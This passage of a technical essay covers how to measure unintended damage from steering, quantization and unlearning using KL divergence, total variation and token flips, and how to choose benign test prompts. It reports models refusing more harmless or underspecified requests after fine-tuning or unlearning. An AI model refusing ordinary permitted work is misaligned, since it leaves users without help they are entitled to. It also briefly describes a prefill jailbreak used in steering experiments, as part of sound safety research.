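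Measuring only the start of each response can miss changes in length. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* computes its loss measure on the first 50 tokens so that long and short answers are comparable. With one of its methods, strong steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, which the researchers could see only because they also counted tokens.

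For quantized models, the choice of positions may matter little. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) measured KL for 28 versions of one Qwen model. Its rank correlation with the average benchmark score was −0.72 when they used all the text in Wikipedia passages and −0.73 when they used only the responses in a set of instructions. This is weak evidence that the choice matters little for steering, because quantization disturbs every position, while a safety intervention may affect only a few.

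### Averages, percentiles and shortened vocabularies

Averaging makes damage at a few positions harder to see in KL, as it does in perplexity, but the median and the 99.9th percentile can reveal it. For example, if a mean KL of 0.02 nats comes from an equal change at every position, both are 0.02 nats, but if it comes from only 1% of positions, the median is zero and the 99.9th percentile is about 2 nats. The 99.9th percentile needs a much larger sample than the mean, because with 1,000 tokens it depends on only one or two of them.

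Even a nearly perfect copy of a model has a few outliers in KL divergence. When the llama.cpp developers compared two 16-bit versions of Llama 3 8B that round numbers differently, the mean KL was 0.000025 nats and the maximum was 0.012, nearly 500 times as high. A researcher should compare a modified model's extreme values with those from a harmless change like this one.

High percentiles of KL show where the model changed but not whether it got worse, so llama.cpp also reports percentiles of the change in the correct token's probability. Roughly symmetric percentiles suggest noise, while a longer negative tail suggests damage. In the 8-bit Llama 3 8B, about one token in a thousand lost at least 6.6 percentage points of probability, and about one in a thousand gained at least 6.4. In a 4-bit version, those tokens lost at least 56 points or gained at least 27, although the median change was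 almost zero.

Storing every probability takes a lot of space; the llama.cpp file for Llama 3 on the WikiText-2 test set is 37 GiB. Felicio kept only the original model's 64 most probable tokens at each position and combined the rest into an "other" category. Across compressed models, KL over the full vocabulary was typically 1.003 times the KL calculated this way.

Without the "other" category, KL can miss serious damage. Suppose the original gives its top 64 tokens 99.9% of the probability, and a damaged model gives them 50%, in the same proportions, with the rest going to junk tokens. KL is 0.69 nats with the category, but zero if the researcher drops it and rescales the 64 probabilities to add up to one. Forced-choice scoring can miss the same damage because it compares only the probabilities of the listed answers.

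### When the computed value is wrong

KL is hardest to compute accurately when the models are nearly identical, which is when researchers most want to rely on it. If the probabilities differ by one part in a thousand, KL is less than one millionth, but the standard formula computes it by adding much larger positive and negative terms. Rounding errors in those terms can exceed the KL itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured the effects of these errors in PyTorch, the library most researchers use for this work.

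One test compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with quantized copies on 16,384 tokens, using 16-bit numbers. For two 8-bit copies, PyTorch's usual KL function understated the mean KL by 19.0% and 4.4%, and returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. With its "mean" setting, the same function returned exactly zero. A second PyTorch function returned infinity for at least 97% of tokens, because many small probabilities had been rounded to zero.

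Users often replace negative KL values with zero, but this hides the problem without correcting the other values. Repairing the function was not enough either, because the 16-bit probabilities passed to it were already inaccurate. Computing KL directly from the logits, with a formula whose terms are never negative, solved the problem. Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before computing probabilities should also be accurate enough for most checks. Yang, Tang and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic for their reference values.

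These errors matter most for small interventions. When the researchers quantized one layer at a time, the true KLs were between 0.00004 and 0.0003 nats, and the usual function gave a negative mean KL for 24 of the 28 layers. An edit to a single layer could easily produce a KL in this range.

Low precision can also produce a real difference between two runs of the same model. Programs usually save intermediate results while generating text but recompute them when reading a finished text. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the true KL between these two ways of running one model was 0.0011 nats. Saving the logits in a compact form adds error too. In llama.cpp's comparison, this gave the unquantized model a KL of 0.00055 from itself, about 40% of the value for the 8-bit version. Before measuring an intervention, a researcher should run the original model against itself through the same steps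 and treat the resulting KL as the smallest change the test can detect.

Rounding also affects token flips. In bfloat16, adjacent representable logit values are typically 0.06 to 0.25 nats apart, so two tokens can tie exactly for first place. Felicio found such ties at 1.16% of positions in the typical case and 6.21% at most. A tiny disturbance can break a tie, and ties accounted for most flips under the smallest changes. Recomputing the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers avoids most ties.

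### KL divergence as a training target

Researchers can also use KL on benign prompts to prevent damage, as Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) did in *Steering Without Side Effects*. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat to resist attempts to get around its safety training. The steering made these attempts somewhat less successful but worsened the model's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

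Their method, KL-then-steer, trains the model to tolerate later steering. During training, the researchers apply a random steering vector at a random strength while the model reads ordinary requests, and adjust the weights to bring the steered model's predictions closer to those of the original, unsteered model. They leave out the steering on some steps so that the model also keeps working normally without it.

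| Steering strength | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, trained | Attack success, original | Attack success, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 6.63 | 92% | 90% |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 86% | 88% |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 74% | 74% |

The attack here gives the model the beginning of a harmful answer to continue. At the moderate strength, training recovered most of the lost quality. At the higher strength, steering had lowered the original model's quality by 1.86 points, and training recovered only 0.50 of them. The results have no standard errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is noise.

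Stickland and colleagues weight the KL divergence by the steered model's probabilities, which is the reverse of the usual direction. Their training therefore penalizes steering more for raising a token's probability than for lowering it.

In principle, this training could cancel the steering even where it is wanted. They suggest this didn't happen because the attacks look unlike the ordinary requests used in training. If so, the training may also do little to protect unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests from the steering. A low KL on prompts like the training ones would also be weak evidence that the model is intact, because the training directly lowers KL on such prompts. Graded answers to separate questions, such as those in MT-Bench, are a better test.

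Numerical error can cause KL training to alter a model that should stay unchanged. If the trained model starts as an exact copy of the original, the correct adjustment is zero, but Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found that standard code can produce a small nonzero one. Yang, Tang and colleagues trained small networks that started as exact copies, with KL as the only objective. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, 32-bit numbers and a high learning rate, the copy's top prediction differed from the original's on 47% of inputs after 300 steps. At a learning rate 100 times lower, it differed on 0.8%. The unsteered steps in KL-then-steer also start from an exact copy, though the much larger adjustments from the steered steps would probably outweigh the error.

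## What a KL value says about behaviour

If steering produces a mean KL of 0.05 nats on benign prompts, the steered model gives each token in the original model's sampled answers about 5% less probability than the original did, as a geometric average. For compressed models, KL gives a rough estimate of how many of the model's choices changed. It is little help in judging whether the answers got worse until it is fairly large.

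### Why token flips grow as the square root of KL

A token flip is a position where the two models' most probable next tokens differ. Suppose the original model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4. The logit of "red" is higher than that of "blue" by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The table shows what happens as an intervention raises the logit of "blue". Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two models' probabilities, which here equals the probability that moved from "red" to "blue".

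| Rise in the logit of "blue" | Remaining lead of "red" | Total variation | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.205 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.0196 |

Doubling a small shift in a model's output probabilities roughly doubles total variation but roughly quadruples KL. KL is zero when the probabilities haven't changed and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there and grows roughly with the square of a small shift.

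"Red" stays on top in all three rows, but a slightly larger shift would flip the top token. A long text has many positions where the top token has a small lead, and the size of that lead varies. If small leads of every size are about equally common, doubling the shift doubles the number of positions where it exceeds the lead. The flip rate is therefore proportional to the shift, and so to the square root of KL.

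Felicio tested this on 802 configurations, each a compressed or perturbed copy of one of 19 open models, run on one of five sets of text. The nine kinds of change included quantization, pruning, layer removal and random weight noise. For a given model and text, all nine followed nearly the same curve, with average deviations of at most 5.5%. The square-root relationship held for KL values up to about 0.25 nats. Above 1 nat, flips were about 20% more common than the relationship predicts.

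An improvement in KL therefore looks larger than the improvement in behaviour. Felicio compared ordinary 4-bit versions of Gemma-3 models with versions that Google had trained to withstand 4-bit rounding. The trained versions had 29–57% of the ordinary versions' KL but 55–77% of their flips.

### Why total variation is easier to read

The flip rate divided by the square root of KL ranged from 0.13 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.05 could therefore mean flips at anywhere from 3% to 13% of positions.

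Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens. Two texts can both have a mean KL of 0.002 nats when one has a KL of 0.002 at every position and the other has a KL of 0.2 at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere. At each affected position in the second text, KL is 100 times as large as in the first, but the logits shift only 10 times as much. Since only a hundredth of the positions are affected, the second text should have about a tenth as many flips.

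Real texts differ in the same way, though less sharply. In solutions to GSM8K problems, the model is nearly certain of most tokens, so a few positions account for most of the KL. In Wikipedia articles, the uncertainty is spread more evenly, and the same mean KL corresponds to about twice as many flips.

Total variation grows in proportion to the shift at every position, so averaging doesn't distort it in this way. Felicio found that the flip rate divided by mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of configurations. For a compressed model, a mean total variation of 0.05 therefore means flips at roughly 5% of positions, whatever the model or text.

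The difference matters when a reader compares numbers from two reports. Felicio compared all pairs of configurations whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the configuration with more flips had the lower value on each measure.

| What the two configurations share | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Model and text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Model only | 8.1% | 0.7% |
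| Neither | 10.8% | 1.3% |

For a single model and text, KL is as good as total variation for ranking compression methods by how many flips they cause. A researcher who can run both the original and compressed models doesn't need either measure for this, because counting the flips directly takes no more computation.

Total variation also limits how much the probability of any behaviour can change at a single position. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which uses total variation to evaluate quantized models, notes that grouping outcomes into categories never increases it. If total variation at the first response token is 0.03, the combined probability of all tokens that could start a refusal has changed by at most 3 percentage points.

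### Where the one-to-one rule may fail

Flips and total variation need not be about equal. Felicio proves only that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the top two probabilities at that position. If the original model gives its first two choices 0.51 and 0.49, moving slightly more than 0.01 from the first to the second is enough for a flip. If it gives its first choice 0.95, that choice can lose 0.30 and still rank first.

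The ratio is near one because compression changes the logits much as random noise would. Felicio simulated pure noise using only the original models' probabilities and reproduced the ratio with an average error of about 4%. Steering isn't random, so it could cause many more or many fewer flips per unit of total variation. Felicio didn't test fine-tuning or adapters (small sets of added weights trained in place of the full model) and says the rule must be checked for them.

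Felicio also made predictions about computer code before testing it. For eight of the original models, the ratio on code was between 0.98 and 1.05, as predicted. For two models new to the study, it fell slightly below the predicted range, to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite. KL did worse on code. In all eight of the original models, at least one compression method departed from the shared KL curve by more than 5.5%, and the largest departure was 43%.

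### Is there a safe threshold?

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, studied how far a model can diverge from the original before it performs worse. They added increasing levels of noise to the weights of six models and, at each level, measured KL and accuracy on tests of reasoning, knowledge, maths, code and retrieval from long documents. All the models kept their baseline accuracy while KL was below 0.01 nats. Above that, maths and code were more sensitive, and retrieval was the most robust. Larger models tolerated more divergence.

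Close to zero, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL, not to its square root, so a model can have many flips without a measurable loss of accuracy. At 0.01 nats, Felicio's range implies flips at 1.3–5.7% of positions. Accuracy probably falls this slowly because noise raises the right token's probability about as often as it lowers it. Most of the effect cancels, and what remains grows with the square of the shift, as KL does. The effects of a steering vector need not cancel. Accuracy could then fall in proportion to the shift, and a small KL would be much weaker evidence that accuracy has held up.

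Even among quantized models, the loss of accuracy at a given KL varies. Helcig and colleagues tested four quantized models released by other groups and made with two methods, QTIP and YAQA. The last column gives the average share of the original model's score that each quantized model kept on seven benchmark measures.

| Quantized model | KL (nats) | Total variation | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
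| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit QTIP | 0.017 | 0.048 | 97.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit QTIP | 0.051 | 0.084 | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 4-bit QTIP | 0.024 | 0.046 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 4-bit YAQA | 0.015 | 0.038 | 99.5% |

The two 8B models follow the square-root relationship closely. KL is 3.0 times as high at 3 bits as at 4, and total variation is 1.7 times as high, which is about the square root of 3.0. But the 70B model with a KL of 0.024 lost almost nothing, while the 8B model with a lower KL of 0.017 lost about 2%. These KL values cover only the original model's ten most probable tokens at each position, so a tool that uses the whole vocabulary may give different ones.

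A threshold of 0.01 doesn't carry over from one text to another either. If half of a text is boilerplate that both models predict perfectly, the mean KL is half what it would be without the boilerplate, though the model is no less damaged. Among the models that Felicio ran on several sets of generated text, the ratio of flips to the square root of KL differed between texts by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, so the KL at a given flip rate differed by the square of that, a factor of about 2.6 to 6.8. A KL of 0.01 on GSM8K answers would correspond to the same flip rate as a KL of 0.0015 to 0.004 on continuations of Wikipedia text.

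For safety interventions, the larger problem is damage concentrated at a few positions. The intervention in the previous section's example made the model refuse a harmless prompt half the time, yet its mean KL was well below 0.01. Noise in the weights rarely causes this kind of damage, so the noise ladder gives little information about it.

### A scale that includes fine-tuning

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of KL, in bits per byte of text, for many kinds of change. The estimates use 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text.

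| Models compared | Typical KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same small model trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same type | 0.95 |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 |

By this measure, fine-tuning changes a model about as much as quantization does. But an ordinary per-token KL can't be compared with values on this scale. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte would be 1.2 nats per token. That is roughly 900 times the 0.00136 nats that the llama.cpp developers report for their 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B.

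The models and rounding methods differ, but the main reason is probably the way Kishino and colleagues estimate KL. They compute the log-probability that each of two models gives to whole passages, take the difference for each passage, and use half the variance of those differences as the estimate. A few passages with unusually large differences can greatly raise the estimate, while an intervention that lowered the log-probability of every passage by the same amount would produce an estimate of zero. The scale is useful for comparisons made in the same way, but it isn't a good test for damage.

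### Distance is not harm

Two models can have the same KL divergence from the original and differ greatly in quality. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B with two methods and compared the results at a KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K, where the flip rates were also nearly equal. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also accounts for the size of each weight's inputs, raised it by 4.8 points.

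Nikolić and colleagues examined the same question using the 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. They measured KL on Wikipedia text and compared it with an average score on tests that included coding, maths, instruction following and the use of software tools. The table gives the rank correlations between KL and that score, where −1 would mean that the score always fell as KL rose.

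| Versions included | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Low KL (up to 0.064 for Qwen, 0.027 for Devstral) | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Higher KL | −0.80 | −0.94 |

Among the low-KL versions, KL didn't help to predict which model scored better. The Qwen version with a KL of 0.050 had the highest score of all 28, at 0.731, while one with a KL of 0.008 scored 0.724. (ByteShape, the company where Nikolić and colleagues work, published the top-scoring version, but a gap this small may well be chance.)

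KL tracked how many answers switched between right and wrong, with a correlation of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral among the low-KL versions. It correlated weakly with the share of switches that were improvements. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that this depends on the task. Two programs can differ in many tokens and both be correct, while a small slip in a calculation can make everything after it wrong.

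The absence of a correlation at low KL is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-offs so that the correlation below them would not be significant. When they instead kept only versions with at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. But both definitions select versions with nearly equal scores, which leaves little difference for KL to predict. Each low-KL group also has only 16 or 17 versions, so the 95% intervals for the correlation are wide, from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral. A moderate relationship is still possible, and the benchmarks may not rank these versions reliably.

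Large KL values do predict a loss in the same data. For both models, every version with a KL above 0.1 scored lower than every version in the low-KL group. Devstral's score fell from about 0.70 for versions close to the original to 0.57 at a KL of 0.65, 0.35 at 1.28 and 0.09 at 3.5. Nikolić and colleagues therefore recommend using KL to reject damaged models, but not to choose among good ones.

This reply works less well for safety interventions, which are meant to change the model. In that case, a large KL value may reflect only a more formal tone or a new way of opening answers.

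### How small changes add up over an answer

When the original model samples the text, the per-token KLs sum to the KL for the whole answer (the chain rule). With an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token answer has a KL of 20 nats.

A KL of 20 nats means that a typical answer from the original model is about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times less probable under the modified model. But any particular long answer is extremely improbable even under the original. If the original's average loss is 0.5 nats per token, its typical 400-token answer has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰ under the original and e⁻²²⁰ under the modified model, so neither is likely to write it again. With a KL of 20 nats, one answer is usually enough to tell which model wrote it, but you can't tell from the KL which model writes better answers.

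Helcig and colleagues tested a much smaller change. They quantized Qwen3-8B to an average of 5.7 bits per weight, which gave a KL of 0.0023 nats. They then generated 15 answers with the original model, always taking its most probable token, and fed them to the quantized model under teacher forcing. The most probable token flipped at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. At that rate, if flips were independent, only about one 400-token answer in 2,000 would have none. Flips tend to cluster, so the true share is higher, but most long answers would still diverge somewhere.

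This divergence did little harm. In a separate test, each model answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions three times, reasoning for about 2,050 tokens on average. The original got 94.1% right and the quantized model 93.8%. A cruder 4-bit version got 94.6% right but used 2.9% more reasoning tokens, a small side effect that doesn't show up in accuracy scores.

The teacher-forced comparison alone could not have established this. Helcig and colleagues describe all 124 flips as minor changes of style, such as synonyms and punctuation. They also find that flips are no more common late in an answer than early, and conclude that errors don't compound. But errors can't compound under teacher forcing, because the quantized model never continues from the tokens it predicts. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the answers would have continued after any of the 124 flips.

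The average KL can't separate harmless rewording from a serious error, because both can produce the same value at a single position. If the original model is evenly split between "big" and "large", and the modified model gives "big" a probability of 0.9, the KL is 0.51 nats. It is also 0.51 nats if the original model is writing the dose of a drug and gives "mg" 0.99 and "g" 0.01, while the modified model gives them 0.57 and 0.43. In the second case, 43% of the modified model's sampled answers would state a dose a thousand times too high.

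If one position in ten changed in either of these ways, the mean KL would be about 0.05. Total variation is nearly the same in both cases (0.40 and 0.42 at the affected position), and a count of token flips misses the wrong dose because "mg" is still the most probable token. Later positions don't reveal the error either, because the supplied text contains "mg" and the modified model continues from there. To see the consequences, a researcher can go to the positions with the highest KL, insert a token that the modified model gives a higher probability than the original did, and let the modified model finish the answer.

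## Choosing the prompts on which nothing should change

Even with a perfect metric, a check gives no information about kinds of input missing from its sample. A researcher who measures KL on a thousand English recipe requests learns a lot about how the model has changed on recipes, but almost nothing about how it has changed on Korean or tax law.

### Damage to a few prompts

Suppose an intervention severely damages a model's responses to one prompt in 200 and leaves the rest unchanged. If the KL on the damaged responses averages 2 nats per token, the mean over all prompts is only 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 nats. In Helcig and colleagues' experiment with noisy weights, models below that level kept their accuracy, so a reader would probably think this model is intact.

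A high percentile can reveal this, as it can damage at a few positions, if the researcher computes one average KL per prompt. The 99th percentile is unaffected, but the 99.9th is 2 nats. With fewer than a few thousand prompts, it is simpler to sort them by KL and read the answers to the twenty with the highest values.

A breakdown by category helps if the damage is clustered. If all the damaged prompts are about medicines, and medicines make up 2% of the set, then a quarter of the medicine prompts are damaged and the mean KL in that category is 0.5 nats.

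None of this works if the sample contains no damaged prompt. If the damage affects 1 in 200 prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of missing it entirely, and a researcher needs about 600 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that is damaged. If *n* random prompts show no damage, the researcher can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3/*n* of such prompts.

A researcher who suspects medicines in advance needs only 11 medicine prompts for the same 95% chance. It therefore helps to divide the benign set into strata (kinds of prompt), include plenty of prompts from each stratum where damage is plausible, and report each stratum separately, because the pooled mean depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher happened to include.

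### What to include

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on legal or medical material and compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, Qwen 3 Next 80B scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, the test of instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. These changes are percentages of the original scores, not percentage points. Testing only on MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed the damage.

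The set should include ordinary chat because exam questions can miss damage to a model's conversation. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested four unlearning methods. One, LLMU, lowered MMLU accuracy by only 2.3 points but reduced the average grade on MT-Bench's conversations from 6.70 to 5.08 out of 10. The chat prompts should include vague requests. Thede and colleagues found that after instruction fine-tuning, Llama models attempted underspecified tasks 17.5% less and Gemma models 54.9% less, because they refused more often.

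In the same study, models lost some of the most ability in languages other than English, up to 29.4% for Llama models. This fits the earlier finding that steering often does more harm outside English. Training on preferences between pairs of answers caused a smaller loss, but it was still around 9%.

Code and maths need their own group of prompts because a model can get worse at them while still recalling facts. Instruction fine-tuning lowered a combined score for knowledge and skills by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, and most of the loss came from maths and code.

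Conversations with several turns were also fragile, with losses of 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. Long documents were mostly unaffected, but they are still worth including in a steering check, because Thede and colleagues did not test steering, and a vector that acts on every token acts many more times in a long context.

The pattern differed between model families. Gemma models kept their ability in other languages but attempted vague tasks much less often, while the Qwen models got worse in other languages but were otherwise generally stable. Damage can therefore be large in one stratum and absent in another, but researchers can't use these results to decide which stratum to skip for a new model or a different kind of intervention.

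### Harmless prompts near the target

The prompts most at risk are often harmless ones that resemble the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close harmless examples were to the forgotten material in the model's internal representations. The closest examples changed most after unlearning.

Unlearning papers have usually tested forgotten and harmless material separately. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, combined the two in one prompt. They used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, and asked about one author the model should have forgotten and one it should still know. A model trained without the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. One unlearned model refused both questions and another answered both correctly, although each had done well when the questions came separately.

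They also replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term that is common in the text to be forgotten. The right answer stayed the same, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. But after RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on text about the unwanted topic, accuracy fell by about 28 points, almost to the level of random guessing.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) repeated this test in *BLUR* with terms drawn at random from a longer list. RMU lost only 11 points, and the other methods lost almost no accuracy or improved slightly, so the damage depends on both the method and the term. They also paired forgotten questions with harmless ones on four benchmarks. On two of them, the overlap with the original model's answer to the harmless question was two to three times lower when a forgotten question came first. That evidence is weaker because they don't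 report how much the original model's answers change when it answers two questions at once.

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *RA²*. They put a question about hazardous biology or computer security before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the ordinary one. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU. RA², their own method, moves activations on unwanted text towards those on ordinary text.

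| Zephyr-7B | MMLU alone | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 42.2% |

The extra question lowered the original model's score by about 2 points and the RMU model's by 27. On MMLU alone, the three unlearned models score within a point of each other.

In another test, Ling and colleagues put one of two short prefaces before the same question, one harmless and one close to the removed topic. Under each preface, they measured how far the model's scores for the four options had moved from the original model's. The difference between these two shifts separates the effect of the topic from the effect of having any preface. It was 1.44 for RMU and 0.07 for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent's difference was small because it had ruined the model equally under both prefaces, so a small difference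 means little unless the model still answers well.

Near-target prompts don't have to mention anything hazardous. Ko and colleagues took keywords from the forgotten material and had a language model write harmless questions about them. On 105 such questions, RMU lowered the average grade from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10, and 45.7% of the answers got the lowest grade, typically because they were incomplete or gibberish. MMLU accuracy fell by only about 1 point.

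The paper reports that 98.7% of answers got the lowest grade on one test. For that test, the researchers trained a second model to find prompts that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept only the worst cases. The result shows that such prompts exist, but not how often the model fails. The keyword questions are better evidence of that, because the researchers wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers.

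A prompt can also be close to the target in form. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) takes patterns from the answers to be forgotten, such as step-by-step solutions or the phrase "fill A with B", and uses them in tasks on harmless topics. A benign set for an intervention against dangerous instructions should therefore include ordinary instructions, such as how to bleed a radiator.

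### Three kinds of specificity

Steering has a similar problem. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) calls an intervention specific if it changes only its target, and distinguishes three kinds of specificity. The paper studies steering that makes models refuse fewer harmless requests or rely on a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training.

| Kind | What should stay the same | Example when steering towards supplied documents |
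|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Exam and maths scores |
| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | Answering from memory when there is no document |
| Robustness | The same related behaviour on unusual or adversarial inputs | Answering from memory when the document is irrelevant |

In tests of five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering mostly preserved general and control specificity but consistently reduced robustness, even when the researchers designed it to preserve the related behaviour. The control test could not detect this problem because its prompts resembled those used to build the steering vectors. Goyal and Daumé list twelve earlier steering papers and benchmarks, of which eight checked general abilities, two checked related behaviour to some extent, and none checked robustness.

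The finding that general abilities were preserved is less secure than the finding about robustness. Each test used 500 questions, and the paper counted abilities as preserved in three cases where MMLU scores fell by 7 or 8 points, because the drops weren't statistically significant. The paper doesn't state how large a drop is acceptable, and few researchers would accept one that large.

### Separate prompts for tuning and testing

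Researchers often choose the layer and strength of an intervention by measuring its side effects on benign prompts. On those same prompts, the chosen setting's side effects then look smaller than they are. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that each lower accuracy by 2 points, and measures each drop with an independent standard error of 1 point. On average, the best-looking setting will appear to lower accuracy by about 0.1 points.

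Training on the benign prompts can hide even more of the damage. Three of the methods that Ko and colleagues tested used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as the material to retain. Scores on TruthfulQA rose from 0.56 to between 0.58 and 0.61, while MT-Bench grades fell for all three. Testing only on TruthfulQA would have made it look as if unlearning had improved the model.

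Adding failed prompts to the training set doesn't solve this. Ko and colleagues added 600 of the prompts their search had found and repeated the unlearning. The average grade on those 600 rose from 1.1 to 2.2, but a new search found other prompts with an average grade of 1.1.

New questions in the same format may also be too similar to the old ones. ECO, one of the methods that Thaker and colleagues examined, uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions. Its developers trained the classifier on the test questions, and it learned to rely on a heading that the testing software adds to each one. The headings of harmless questions usually contained "college", unlike those of forbidden questions. Without the headings, the classifier was right only 37% of the time. It is therefore safer to take the final test prompts from sources and formats not used in tuning.

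### Labelling intended changes in advance

Some prompts are so close to the target that a change on them may be intended. After RMU, accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. In the benchmark for which RMU was developed, virology is knowledge to keep, so by that standard the drop is damage, but a researcher who wanted to remove expert virology might accept it.

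Requiring no change near the target can also weaken the intervention. In experiments with image classifiers, *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) found that holding performance on neighbouring images fixed from the start made forgetting less complete.

Ko and colleagues exclude a prompt if the forgotten material contains its answer. For RMU, that material came from biomedical papers, which contain many harmless facts, and only 105 of 1,000 candidate questions passed both this filter and a check that they were well formed. The rule avoids counting intended losses as damage, but it also leaves the loss of much ordinary biology uncounted.

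Ling and colleagues use a narrower exclusion. They count an answer as benign, and so to be preserved, if it neither conveys the knowledge to be removed nor helps someone infer or retrieve it. This still requires judgement, as with Hu and colleagues' example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines, an ordinary medical question about a substance that is also a dangerous toxin.

Researchers can settle such cases by asking how a model that had never learned the topic would respond. Ling and colleagues compared their unlearned models with one whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. The filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart should answer harmless questions similarly, so if an unlearned model answers very differently from both, that suggests damage. Most researchers won't have such a pair of models, but they can still use the same question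 to decide how to label prompts.

The labels should be final before anyone sees the modified model's answers. Below is one possible set for the intervention described at the start, which is meant to stop a chatbot from helping to defraud an elderly relative.

| Prompt | Label | What counts as damage |
|---|---|---|
| How do I claim a tax refund? | Keep | A refusal or a worse answer |
| How can I tell if a caller is trying to defraud my grandmother? | Keep | A refusal or a worse answer |
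| A request for help with fraud, followed by a question about bread | Split | A refusal or a worse answer on the bread question only |
| Write a scene in which a con man charms a widow | Undecided | Nothing, but report any change separately |
| A request for help with fraud | Change | Nothing |

Two people can label the prompts independently and mark any they disagree on as undecided. If many prompts are undecided, the intervention's goal probably needs a clearer definition. A "keep" prompt is useful only if the original model answers it well, so the researcher should check this before using the prompt.

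The researcher also has to decide which kinds of change count as damage. Thede and colleagues treat shorter answers as a form of forgetting, and by that measure Llama models lost 35.8% after instruction fine-tuning. They acknowledge that not every such change is harmful, and someone who wants concise answers might welcome this one. They set thresholds for losses in advance, from "minor" at 1–5% to "catastrophic" above 20%. But their suite averages only about 690 questions per benchmark, so a "minor" loss for one model on one benchmark may be only sampling error.

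## Testing instruction following and open-ended answers

Some damage appears only when a model has to continue from its own output. Even well-chosen prompts therefore reveal little if the researcher reads only the first token of each answer, or if the context comes from a fixed text instead of the model's own output.

### What goes wrong only in free generation

Mistakes in a long calculation carry forward. If a damaged model gets 1% of its steps wrong, about 18% of 20-step solutions will contain an error, and most of those will end in a wrong answer. Teacher forcing hides this, because the text supplies the right result of every earlier step.

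Loops develop in a similar way, because each time a model repeats a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Suppose a damaged model repeats the sentence it has just written 1% of the time, but 50% of the time if it has already repeated it once, and 90% if it has done so twice. In an answer of 20 sentences, the chance of at least one repetition is about 17%. About half of those answers will repeat the sentence a second time, and most of those will keep repeating it. If the researcher supplies a normal text instead, the text doesn't contain these repetitions, so the test measures only the 1% chance.

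A steered model can also drift away from the question. It may insert a sentence about the target concept into an answer about pruning roses, which makes further sentences about that concept more likely.

Failure to stop barely changes the loss measured under teacher forcing. A model ends each answer with one special token. If damage lowers that token's probability at the natural end from 0.95 to 0.30, 70% of the model's own answers will run past that point. The loss on the token rises by 1.15 nats, but the average over 400 tokens rises by only 0.003 nats.

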